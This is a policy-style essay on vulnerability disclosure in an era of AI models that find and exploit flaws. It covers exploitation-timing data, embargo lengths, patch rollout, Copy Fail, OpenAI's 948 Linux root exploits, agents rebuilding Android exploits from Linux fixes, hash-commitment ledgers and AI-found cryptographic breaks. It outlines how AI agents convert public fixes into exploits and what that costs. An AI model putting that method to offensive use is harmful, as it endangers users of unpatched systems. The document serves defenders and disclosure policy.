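| Source | What it measures | Result |
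|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues, from CISA's catalogue | Median time from CVE record to listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 in 2023, −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Share of newly exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of the CVE record | 23.6% in 2024, 29.0% in 2025, 23.4% in early 2026 |
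| VulnCheck | Median time from CVE record to its own list of exploited flaws | Down from 120 days to 80 in early 2026 |

Both can be right. Suppose attackers use ten flaws, and each flaw's patch and CVE record come out on the same day. They attack seven of the flaws a week after the patch and the other three on the day of the patch. The mean time from patch to attack is about 5 days, and 30% of the flaws are attacked by the day of disclosure. If they instead attack those three 40 days before the patch, the mean drops to −7 days, but the share is still 30%, and the typical flaw is still attacked a week after its patch.

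A negative mean is therefore weak evidence of how quickly attackers learn from fixes. It can only occur if attackers used some flaws before any patch existed, which means they found those flaws some other way. The mean also depends on which cases Mandiant sees. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), the report's figures come from the company's investigations of targeted attacks. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) discusses the −7 days in connection with spies who break into routers and other network equipment, and such groups are more likely than most attackers to know of secret flaws. Most of the fall in the mean since 2018 also came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

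VulnCheck's share is steadier, but Garrity (2026) points out in *State of Exploitation 2026* that the date of the CVE record only approximates when defenders learn of a flaw. For Firefox, the fix may be public weeks before the record. If attackers often used those weeks, more flaws should count as attacked on or before the day of the record, but so far neither VulnCheck's data nor CISA's show such a rise.

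VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a drop in the median from 120 days to 80, which is the best sign in these records that attacks might be speeding up. This median is much longer than the one from CISA's catalogue because it includes flaws that attackers first used long after disclosure. It may have fallen because attackers are getting to known flaws sooner, but the surge in CVE records would also lower it, even if attackers worked no faster, because more of the flaws available to them are new.

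### Why attacks may lag behind the demonstrations

Lbath and colleagues give two possible explanations. Defenders may have handled more and worse flaws without falling behind. Or attackers may not yet use AI on a large scale, or may use it in ways the catalogues don't capture. The records are consistent with both explanations.

The first explanation doesn't fit the timing very well. A first attack needs only one unpatched victim, and there are many. According to a Verizon report cited by Lbath and colleagues, organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. Good defence can reduce the damage, but it is unlikely to have kept the time to first attack steady while attackers became much faster.

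The second is more plausible, partly because the records end too early. CISA's figures for 2026 cover flaws with records published up to mid-July, and VulnCheck's cover the first half of the year. Both periods end before August, when Z.ai released the open model GLM 5.3. Until then, only Anthropic and its selected partners had access to Mythos Preview. Flaws disclosed from August on will be a better test.

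Attackers may also have had little reason to hurry, because older exploits still work if most organisations leave known flaws open for months. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker with an exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. VulnCheck counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, compared with 884 in all of 2025. That is about 12% more than half the 2025 total, a far smaller rise than the growth in disclosed flaws.

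Some attacks would leave few traces. A person whose browser sends a file to a stranger while loading a page will probably never know, and a flaw can't enter a catalogue until somebody finds evidence that it was used. The steady medians therefore aren't a sign that the demonstrations were exaggerated.

### Holding back the details after a fix

People who find vulnerabilities have traditionally held back the full technical details for some time after a fix is released, so that users could install it first. That delay protects users less if a model can work out the details from the fix within hours.

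Project Zero gave up its 30-day wait for this reason. Silvanovich adds that the wait can do harm by creating a "false sense of secrecy". An administrator who thinks attackers don't know the details yet may put off the update until the end of the month.

Anthropic has only shortened its wait, from 45 days to 30. It may publish sooner if the details are already public or would help defenders against ongoing attacks, and later if the fix is unusually hard to install or the software is very widely used. The wait is slightly at odds with its own researchers' finding that Mythos Preview needed less than a day to write eight Firefox exploits. But it still has a purpose, because the researchers got exploits from fewer than half of the 18 fixes they tested, and many criminals would rather follow a finished description than set up and pay for an AI search.

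How much it helps to wait before publishing the details depends on how fast people install updates. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable computers, half of which had the patch after 27 days with silent updates and after 41 days with manual ones. If a constant share of the unpatched computers updates each day, the following shares are still vulnerable when the details come out.

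| Wait after the fix | Silent updates | Manual updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 30 days | 46% | 60% |
| 45 days | 31% | 47% |

Anthropic's shorter wait therefore exposes an extra 13 to 15% of computers to attackers who need the published details. Waiting doesn't hinder attackers who can work out an attack from the fix alone, so its benefit shrinks as more attackers learn to do this.

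Defenders, meanwhile, need the details from the first day. Many companies receive more patches than they can install and must choose which to install first. If they have only a short advisory, they rely on the vendor's judgement. Microsoft rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and took full control of the machine with one that Microsoft had put in the lowest category. A company that sorted its patches by these ratings might have fixed that flaw last.

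Details also help a company check whether someone has already attacked it, because the company needs to know what traces the attack leaves. Anthropic's exception for ongoing attacks covers part of this need, but defenders may not notice an ongoing attack until they know what to look for. Outside researchers can also use the details to check whether the fix is complete.

Defenders could use AI to recover the missing details. Producing crashes for the 18 Windows flaws with Mythos Preview cost about $2,200 in total, which a large company could easily afford. But a thousand companies doing this separately would spend $2.2 million to learn what the finders already knew. Most small organisations wouldn't do it, and an attacker needs to recover the details of only one useful flaw.

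A fixed wait of 30 days looks too long for software that updates itself within a week or two, and too short for equipment that people update once a year. Mozilla's practice of opening its bug reports once most users have updated makes more sense because the timing depends on when users install the fix. An outside finder would have trouble doing the same. Mozilla can easily learn how many people run each version of Firefox, but nobody knows how many products contain an old copy of the image library. A vendor could help by telling the finder when most of its users have updated.

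### Getting fixes to users sooner

Browser makers have already shortened the time between writing a fix and releasing it. Mozilla moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule and has followed a faster release cycle since September 2026. Chrome also updates weekly. With weekly releases, if fixes enter the public code at random times and each goes into the next release, the average wait is three and a half days, and about 71% of fixes are public for more than 48 hours before users can get them. GLM 5.3 needed no more than 48 hours to turn a fix into a working attack. The six Firefox versions it attacked came out over about 40 days, so Mozilla was already releasing one nearly every week.

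Ament and colleagues therefore also advise developers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them. Attackers and users would then see each fix at the same time, as they usually do with Windows. A company such as Mozilla can test a fix internally, but a volunteer project may need outsiders to review its code and public systems to test it. The Linux kernel's developers chose public patches partly for that reason. Such projects can more easily release a fix soon after it becomes public than keep it private.

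Canonical, which makes the Linux distribution Ubuntu, is moving its kernel updates to a two-week cycle. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the growing number of CVE records had created a large backlog and pressure to deliver fixes faster. A fix finished at a random point in the cycle will wait a week on average. That is slow compared with the demonstrations, but a faulty kernel update can stop a server from starting, so Canonical has good reason to test each one carefully.

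A published fix doesn't protect a computer until it is installed. Automatic updates help, although even silent ones took 27 days to reach half of the computers in the research above. Company networks can be much slower. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a patch for programs on office computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. But Microsoft's Autopatch service, which manages updates for companies, typically offers a patch to 90% of a company's devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. The remaining delay is partly deliberate, because a gradual rollout lets a company catch a faulty update before it reaches every machine.

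Software that contains other people's code has to update as well. In a study that Lbath and colleagues cite, projects accepted 65% of the security updates that a tool automatically proposed for such code, and only 3% broke the software. Projects with good tests could reasonably accept these updates without waiting for a person to approve them. This would help the browser that uses our image library, though the phone makers would still have to send their own updates to customers.

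Temporary protections can cover some of the remaining time. Canonical aims to get users' systems into a safer state within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure, for instance by telling them how to work around it. It promises to tell users if it knows of no safe workaround. Two days is about the time limit that Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, so temporary protections could reach some users before an exploit exists, which a two-week update cycle usually can't do.

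Workarounds also have drawbacks. Advice to switch off image previews reveals to attackers that the flaw is in the previews, so a vendor should publish it only if many users can act on it quickly. Users also have to give up a feature they use, and some can't. Xiao and colleagues mention medical devices and industrial control systems, which may have fixed maintenance dates or must run without interruption. Their owners can separate them from the internet and office networks, as government guidance recommends, although Lbath and colleagues found no measurements of how well this works.

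## What to publish: results, exploit code or the finding tool

After telling the maintainer about the flaw in the image library, whoever found it still has to decide what to tell everyone else. For a long time the main choice was whether to include exploit code in the advisory. A company whose AI system finds hundreds of flaws can also publish statistics, a sealed record of each finding, the prompts used to find the flaws, or the model itself.

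### From a count to a model

| Released | Defenders gain | Other researchers gain | Attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of flaws | An idea of how much patching lies ahead | A figure they can't check | Almost nothing |
| Hash commitment | Nothing they can act on | Later proof of what the finder knew | Nothing until the finder reveals the text |
| Advisory | The versions to replace | The type of flaw | A program to look at |
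| Technical account | Signs of an attack, a basis for judging urgency | A way to check the fix | Most of the plan for an exploit |
| Reproducer | A test of their own machines | Confirmation that the flaw is real | A tested starting point |
| Working exploit | Proof of the damage, a trial of their defences | New techniques to study | A finished attack |
| Tool or prompts | A way to search their own code | A way to repeat the work | A way to find unreported flaws |
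| Model | The same, for any software | A system they can examine and adapt | The same, with no supervision if they can download it |

The order isn't strict. A technical description of a simple flaw may be all an attacker needs, but an attacker who has a reproducer for a complicated one can still have weeks of work left.

Counts are the safest thing to publish, but they are easy to misread. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, did so twice in several hundred attempts. Mozilla had already patched these flaws, so the figures gave attackers nothing to use. But Anthropic was counting successful attempts, and a reader who sees only the number could think Firefox had 181 separate flaws.

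A detailed account of one flaw can now make it easier to find similar flaws in other programs. For OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, engineers built a system that reads old CVE records, extracts the pattern behind each flaw and searches other programs for the same mistake. OpenAI says this turned up many additional issues. Attackers can build the same kind of system, so publishing the details of a flaw in one image library may expose other libraries whose maintainers haven't been told. A careful finder would run that search before publishing.

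### Sealing a finding with a hash

A hash commitment lets a finder prove later that it had a finding, without revealing it now. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these commitments, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026.

Suppose Claude had found the image library's flaw. Anthropic would first write a record with the project's name, the type of flaw, its place in the code, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. According to Anthropic, the record's fields are always in the same order, with no spaces between them, so that the same information always produces the same text. Anthropic would then run this text through SHA-3-512, a public function that turns any text into a 512-bit string, always the same one for the same text. Changing one letter of the text changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string.

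At first, the ledger shows only this string and a date. Once Anthropic has sent the report, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery to the ledger. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends, and it normally publishes the record then too. Anyone can then download the record, run it through the same function and compare the result with the string in the ledger. If Anthropic had changed "medium" to "critical" in the meantime, the two strings wouldn't match.

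The record has to be long for this to be safe, because an attacker can't guess the exact wording of a full description by trying every possibility. If the record held only a project and a type of flaw, an attacker could try 10,000 projects with 50 types each, and a computer could check all 500,000 guesses in seconds.

A match proves that the text hasn't changed since Anthropic published the hash. It is weaker proof of the date, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can therefore rely only on the day when someone other than Anthropic saved a copy of the ledger. An independent archive could easily fix this by saving regular copies.

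A match also doesn't prove that the flaw is real, serious or new, because false claims can be hashed too. A dishonest finder could commit to a thousand guesses and later reveal only the twenty that turned out to be right. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder because the company never removes a hash. Outsiders can therefore count the withdrawn entries, though they can't read the ones that Anthropic withdrew before revealing them. The ledger has 2,262 more entries than Anthropic's count of reported flaws because it also includes findings that the company hasn't yet reported, has withdrawn or has marked as duplicates.

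Commitments do little for users, who can't act on a string of characters. They are most useful for settling who found what, but could also help measure rediscovery. When another researcher publishes a flaw for which Anthropic has already published a commitment, Anthropic could reveal its record and show how much time passed between the two discoveries. A few hundred such cases would give a much better estimate of the rediscovery rate than those finders now use to set their deadlines.

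### Copy Fail

The finders of Copy Fail published nearly everything at once. Copy Fail is a mistake in the Linux kernel's encryption code, present since 2017, that lets anyone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The Stack's *Linux bug "Copy Fail"* reports that the finders' tool, Xint Code, had run a language model on the kernel for "about an hour".

In April 2026 the finders announced the kernel flaw on a website, *Copy Fail*, together with a 732-byte Python script. They said that the same script worked on every Linux distribution shipped since 2017, and they showed it taking over four of them in a single recording. Kernel exploits often depend on winning a race between two operations or on details that differ between kernel versions, but this one did not depend on either. In their FAQ, the finders compare it with Dirty Cow, an older kernel flaw whose exploit took several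 attempts and sometimes crashed the machine.

The kernel's developers had already fixed the flaw quietly. According to Techzine, nobody had told the distributions' private mailing list beforehand, which frustrated some people. When the script came out, the major distributions had no fixed kernel to offer. On 4 May, Borecraft (2026), a small technical site, listed the fix in kernel versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0, and noted that users of older kernels still had to wait for their distributions to adapt the fix. In its entry for Copy Fail, dated 18 May, UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists a patch as available, the exploit as public and attacks as under way.

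The finders stress how many machines are vulnerable and how reliably the script works, which are good reasons for administrators to act at once. They also point out that a remote attacker first needs another way to run programs on the machine, such as a hole in a website. The distributions' problem was the lack of warning, because a company that learns about a flaw from a public exploit can't have an update ready. This is partly because people who report flaws under the kernel's own guide are not supposed to contact the distributions until the maintainers have accepted a fix. That explains the silence before the fix, but not the release of a script before the distributions had packaged the fix.

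The disclosure order looks fairly good by CERT/CC's criteria, because the fix was ready before the exploit was public. But this didn't help most users, because their distributions hadn't shipped the fix yet.

The script let defenders test whether a machine was vulnerable and whether a temporary protection worked. A harmless reproducer could have done most of this, but the flaw was so simple that an attacker would need little effort to turn the reproducer into a working exploit.

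Withholding only the script would probably have delayed attackers very little. The website's one-line summary names the faulty component and the kernel features that an attacker combines with it, and a 732-byte program can't contain much more. The finders would have protected users better by withholding the whole account for a week or two while the distributions prepared updates. Even then, the protection would have been imperfect because the fix was already public, and SiCk showed a few days later with Dirty Frag how much a person can learn from a fix.

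### The record of published exploits

There is little research on whether publishing exploit code causes more attacks. The count by Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues shows that such code was rare but does not measure the harm it did. The clearest historical case is the worms of 2001, some of which reused published code.

Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra came closer to measuring harm in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011). They studied security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company, and compared flaws that finders disclosed immediately with flaws that went through a vendor first. Attacks on the first group began to spread sooner and reached slightly more of the clients, but their total volume was slightly lower. One plausible reason is that defenders also reacted sooner, which made the flaws less useful to attackers.

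These results don't strongly support either side. The effects on reach and volume were small and went in opposite directions. The study also compared ways of disclosing a flaw, which is a different question from whether to include an exploit. The attackers it studied had to write their own exploits or wait for someone else's, so published code was more valuable to them than it is to someone with a capable model.

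GitHub had to decide whether to allow exploit code because researchers keep much of theirs there. In March 2021, it removed an exploit for Microsoft Exchange, an email server that attackers were breaking into at the time. Researchers protested, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. That June, GitHub revised its rules to explicitly allow exploit code but forbid people from using the site to directly support unlawful attacks, such as by delivering malware to victims. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict an exploit to disrupt an attack that is distributing it through the site.

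This rule is easy to defend for single exploits, because GitHub would be a poor judge of which ones do more good than harm. But the rule depends on how people use the site and sets no limit on how much they post. GitHub wrote it when nobody had a thousand working kernel exploits to upload. A researcher who had that many could apparently upload them all in one day without breaking the rule, as long as no attack was using GitHub to spread them.

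### OpenAI's 948 kernel exploits

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published *A thousand fewer paths to root*, about an automated system that finds flaws in the Linux kernel, builds exploits for them and writes patches. In a single run that cost about $1.2 million in computing, the system confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user become root, the account with full control of a Linux machine.

The system first picked out the parts of the kernel most worth searching. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian news report, says this narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the code. Other agents then looked for flaws in those lines, tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine, and turned the successful attempts into exploits that could bypass the kernel's usual defences.

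| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

*OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (Radar Digital, 2026) also reports 1,724 flaws, 1,169 exploits and 291 demonstrations of leaked information. OpenAI could have announced the flaws or the total exploits, but it chose the root exploits, a smaller and more meaningful number. The study by Householder and colleagues found 3,164 flaws with public exploits across all kinds of software in six years. OpenAI produced almost a third as many root exploits for one program, and the run and its analysis took ten days.

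The average cost was $1,279 per flaw, including the failures and the patches. OpenNET notes that contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for an exploit of this kind, or 16 to 55 times as much. The cost was also falling quickly. In July, OpenAI had used an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to exploit 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. In June it had reported only 24 root exploits for the kernel.

OpenAI released the counts, the costs and a description of the system's stages. According to Radar Digital, it withheld the technical details of at least ten exploitation techniques that were new even to the outside experts it consulted. OpenAI had said in June that it withholds the mechanics of its exploits while disclosure is under way. If it followed that practice, it also withheld most of the 948 exploits, because the flaws they target were still open.

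The maintainers got more than the public did. People at OpenAI review the system's results before forwarding them, and the company had sent hundreds of reports with proposed patches, starting with the most serious. Its partners in Patch the Planet are helping with the rest. By the end of the ten days, the kernel's developers had merged fixes for 61 of the flaws and were preparing patches for another 43, and 299 more were under public discussion. Other people did some of this work independently. The other 545 flaws, more than half, had no fix, no patch in preparation and no public discussion.

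The 299 fall under the kernel's rules for AI-found bugs, which let an attacker read a proposed patch before users can install it. Attackers can also learn from OpenAI's headline that a determined search of such patches will pay off. The added risk is small, since the Dirty Frag episode had already shown this, but it is a reason to announce the count after most of the fixes are out.

Waiting would have kept useful advice in OpenAI's statistics from defenders. Google runs a contest called kernelCTF on a kernel with many features switched off. According to OpenNET, 21 of OpenAI's root exploits worked there, compared with 948 on an ordinary distribution. The agents may not have tried equally hard to adapt every exploit, so the gap probably overstates the protection. Even so, a company can conclude that switching off kernel features it doesn't need blocks many attacks, including attacks through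 flaws that nobody has reported. OpenAI could tell people this without publishing any exploit code. Researchers outside the company can't check the figures now, but a ledger like Anthropic's would let them check the count of 948 later.

A fix can also set attackers back even if no one publishes an exploit. In the spring, OpenAI found a Firefox flaw that Mozilla patched two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew, and OpenAI says the patch was the reason.

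### When a model can rebuild the exploit

Withholding an exploit protects users only if attackers can't easily make their own. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) tested how easily AI agents can make exploits for Android phones, whose kernels are based on Linux. Google and the phone makers take months to pass on many of the Linux developers' fixes, so a published Linux fix often reveals a flaw that phones still have.

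The two researchers gave agents running publicly available models the title, description and code of each Linux fix. The agents had no reproducer and no web search, so they couldn't copy a published exploit. They had to trigger the flaw from an ordinary app on a virtual phone, then turn it into an attack that took full control. A separate system tested each finished app on a freshly started virtual phone with the normal defences on.

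The agents reproduced 38 of 152 candidate flaws and exploited 17. A successful case took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and cost a median of $321 in model fees. When the researchers ran each exploit ten times, the median success rate was 90%. Adapted versions worked in 12 of 14 trials on real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones.

An attacker would pay more than $321 per exploit, because that figure leaves out failed attempts. If the 21 flaws that the agents reproduced but couldn't exploit had each cost the same, the price would be about $720 per working exploit. The 114 flaws that they couldn't reproduce would raise it further, but it would still be a very low price for control of a phone.

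The agents couldn't reproduce most of the candidate flaws. They exploited 45% of the flaws they could reproduce, but only 11% of all the candidates. The effect of publishing a reproducer is probably smaller than this fourfold difference, because many of the 114 flaws they couldn't reproduce may be impossible to trigger from an ordinary app, in which case nobody could have published a reproducer for them. But the difference is a reason to think that withholding reproducers, as the kernel's developers ask, still slows some attackers down.

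Keeping quiet also did harm. Only 3 of the 17 exploited flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study, so phone makers had little reason to hurry with the other 14. In the eight cases where a Pixel model received a fix, that fix arrived a median of 181 days after the Linux fix. Of the Pixel system images the researchers checked, 64% contained at least one studied flaw whose CVE record was already public on the day Google released the image. An attacker could have built the exploits in less than a day, while the people responsible for the phones apparently didn't know that the flaws mattered to them.

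A finder with a working exploit can help by sending it privately to the companies that ship the affected code. The exploit proves that the flaw is dangerous on their product, which a Linux patch doesn't. Shehada and Qian likewise suggest that maintainers use automatic exploitation to learn which fixes are urgent. Publishing the exploit would prove the same thing to everyone, but it would also give attackers a working exploit for the six months before the phones get their fix.

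Withholding code still matters, but mainly against attackers who lack the money, skill or patience to make their own. That group includes many criminals, since setting up virtual phones and supervising agents takes skill and patience as well as money, but not government agencies or well-organised gangs. Withholding also matters more when there are many exploits. Publishing one kernel exploit saves a capable attacker perhaps $1,300. Publishing all 948 would give every attacker $1.2 million of work for free and let them choose the exploit that fits each victim.

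### Releasing the tool

If OpenAI published its model and prompts but none of its exploits, anyone with $1.2 million could probably find hundreds of the same flaws. An attacker needs only one, which costs $1,279 to find on average. Releasing the tool therefore helps a serious attacker almost as much as releasing its results.

Attackers who had the tool but not its results would each have to pay for a search, which might find different flaws from the first. But a tool keeps working after its first results are obsolete, and it works on programs that its makers never scanned. An exploit for the Linux kernel endangers Linux users until they update, while a model that can find such exploits also endangers users of an obscure image library whose maintainer has never received a report. The maintainer can use the model too, and can run it again after every change.

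Scanning important software before the release makes flaws more expensive for attackers to find. If developers fix nine tenths of the 948 flaws, and searching is the only cost, the same search finds a tenth as many flaws and each costs ten times as much, about $12,800. If they fix only the 61 that had been fixed after ten days, the cost per flaw rises by about 7%. The true increases would be smaller, because some of the money goes on writing exploits and patches, which costs the same however rare the flaws are. A company that wants this benefit therefore has to delay the release until the flaws are fixed, not just until the scan is finished.

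The big AI companies restrict their strongest tools instead. OpenAI announced a new security model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* the day after its kernel report. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a few approved customers can use it at first, because of concerns that others could use it to make cyberattacks much worse. It may be the model that produced the 948 exploits. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, describes the model used for those exploits only as an unreleased cyber model, while OpenNET names two older models.

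Such restrictions give defenders time, though perhaps not much. About four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview, GLM 5.3 came out, and it did almost as well at building browser exploits. That is long enough for a browser maker with weekly updates to fix a great deal, but shorter than the 181 days that Linux fixes took to reach Pixel phones.

A restricted model also leaves out many of the people who need it. A lone volunteer is less likely than a large company to get approval or to have the staff to use it. Patch the Planet partly makes up for this by sending engineers who have access. Its engineers also built tools that projects can run themselves to remove duplicates, sort reports and write patches. These tools are the safest parts of such a system to release widely, because they help maintainers work through a queue of reports but do little to help an attacker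 find a new flaw.

Companies can also share the findings more widely than the model. In May 2026, Anthropic loosened the sharing rules for Project Glasswing, which let its partners pass on what they had learned more freely. A bank outside the programme can then protect itself against a flaw without getting a tool that finds others. Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely. If each organisation that hears of an unfixed flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 11% with 12 organisations and 80% with 160. Partners should share the details of an unfixed flaw only with organisations that can do something about it. General lessons, such as which kernel features to switch off, carry much less risk and can go to everyone.

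## Attack methods that no single vendor can patch

The flaw in the image library is one missing check, which one maintainer can add. But suppose someone finds a mathematical weakness in a message encryption method that thousands of programs use. Every program that follows the method correctly has the weakness, so no vendor can remove it by fixing a bug, and a 90-day deadline doesn't put pressure on any particular vendor. Ways of making AI models misbehave raise a similar problem, because the same trick often works on models from several companies, and possibly none of them knows how to stop it completely.

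### HAWK, a candidate nobody used yet

A digital signature lets a computer confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Future quantum computers could forge most of the signatures in use today, so NIST is choosing replacements in a public competition. The main attraction of one candidate, HAWK, was its efficiency. It was one of nine schemes that reached the third round in May 2026, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

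Two months later, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much faster attack on it. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. An attacker who can find the shortest distance between points in certain lattices can work out a key that signs messages as the victim. Finding that distance takes exponentially more work as the number of dimensions grows. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, prove that an attacker on HAWK-n needs to solve this problem only in n/2 + 1 dimensions, which is 257 for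 HAWK-512. They estimate that this reduces the work of recovering a HAWK-512 key from 2^150 operations to 2^108, a factor of about four trillion. By the estimating method in HAWK's own specification, the new exponent is about 81, which is closer to the "half" in Anthropic's announcement. Either amount of work is still far beyond any computer.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the full method and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. It also released code that recovers keys for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target. The Hacker News (2026) reports that recovering a key takes under four hours on one large server, and that the code rejects every other size. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, because doubling its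 parameters would have made it uncompetitive.

HAWK had no users to protect, but the weeks of secrecy let the people who knew the scheme best check the result before it became public. Other researchers were close behind. A preprint dated 17 July described a weaker attack by a different route, and its author later attributed the attack to GPT-5.6, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) adds that later in the same week, a human reached results similar to Claude's. The human's results are weaker evidence of independent discovery than the preprint if that person had already heard that an attack existed.

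### Why cryptographers usually publish at once

A competition like NIST's works only if people publish their attacks. In the December 2025 message *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu encouraged researchers to attack the candidates and look for errors in their security proofs. If an attack stays secret, NIST could standardise a weak scheme, which would be far more expensive to replace later.

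Attacks also build on one another. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make HAWK much weaker, but they didn't know of one that HAWK had until Mythos Preview found it. If they had kept their proof secret because it might help an attacker, HAWK would probably have gone further in the competition with the same flaw.

Other experts also need the details to check whether an attack works. On 25 June, a different team published what it thought might be a far more damaging attack on HAWK, and said it had not tested its assumptions. Saarinen spent two days testing the attack with the help of two AI models, found that one assumption fails, and published the result ten days after the paper came out (*On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026). If the team had announced only that HAWK was broken, nobody could have corrected it so quickly.

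Checking is harder when the attack is impractical to run. Along with the HAWK result, Anthropic published a faster attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, weakened from ten rounds to seven. The attack poses no practical threat because it requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. Mythos Preview developed it in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Saarinen has therefore proposed that AI-assisted attacks always come with a proof that a computer can check or a working demonstration on a smaller target, which would let others verify an attack as a reproducer lets them verify a bug report.

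### Ciphers already in use

Publishing an attack is harder to accept when people depend on the scheme it breaks, as they do on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging, software updates and cryptocurrency. Replacing it means changing software and hardware at both ends of every connection. Google has been working on the move to quantum-resistant methods since 2016 and aims to finish in 2029. Some users can never move. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that up to 2.3 million bitcoin sit in vulnerable accounts that appear dormant, many probably because the owners lost their keys.

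Replacement also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. A patched program is safe from the old exploit, but an eavesdropper who stored encrypted traffic in 2026 can decrypt it whenever a good enough attack becomes available. This is less of a problem for signatures, because a forger has to act while people still trust the old key.

Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, found that a future quantum computer could break elliptic-curve keys with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. They withheld the quantum circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the attack, arguing that disclosure rules already allow long delays for flaws that are hard to fix. But they wanted people to believe the new estimate, because an organisation that overestimates the hardware needed for an attack may put off replacing its cryptography.

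Google's solution was a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. Google published a hash commitment to its secret circuit and a program that checks whether a circuit correctly performs the most computationally demanding step of the attack on 9,000 random inputs. The program derives these inputs from the circuit, so Google couldn't pick easy ones. The proof shows that the program accepted the committed circuit. Google said it had also consulted the US government, and it urged other teams to follow its example (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*).

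Within weeks, the security firm Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's program to produce an accepted proof of an even better circuit that didn't exist, as it explains in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Google fixed the bugs, and its estimate still stood. About two months after Google's announcement, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits that matched Google's. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Schrottenloher's circuits need about 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations.

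Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement at Google, congratulated Schrottenloher and gave several reasons why the secret was bound to come out. The main idea was already in one of the team's earlier papers. Announcing a secret also attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Gidney (2026) concludes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, "We should just publish openly."

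The earlier paper made this method unusually hard to keep secret, so other methods would probably stay secret for longer than two months. Losing the secret also did no immediate harm, because nobody has a quantum computer that could run the circuits. But Gidney's point about announcements applies to anyone who publishes a result and withholds the method. Even a secret that lasted five times as long would have come out well before 2029.

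### The weaknesses of December 2026

When Anthropic published the HAWK attack, it asked what researchers should do if a model broke cryptography that people actually use. It soon had to answer that question. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had "found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet". Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic discover encryption flaws with AI* (2026) reports that they had already told the US government. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's quantum-resistant standards were unaffected.

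BagheeraAltered (2026) notes in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* that the companies withheld their methods and didn't say which algorithms are affected, what an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer. They also added safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. Both companies plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in the first half of 2027, starting with the most critical.

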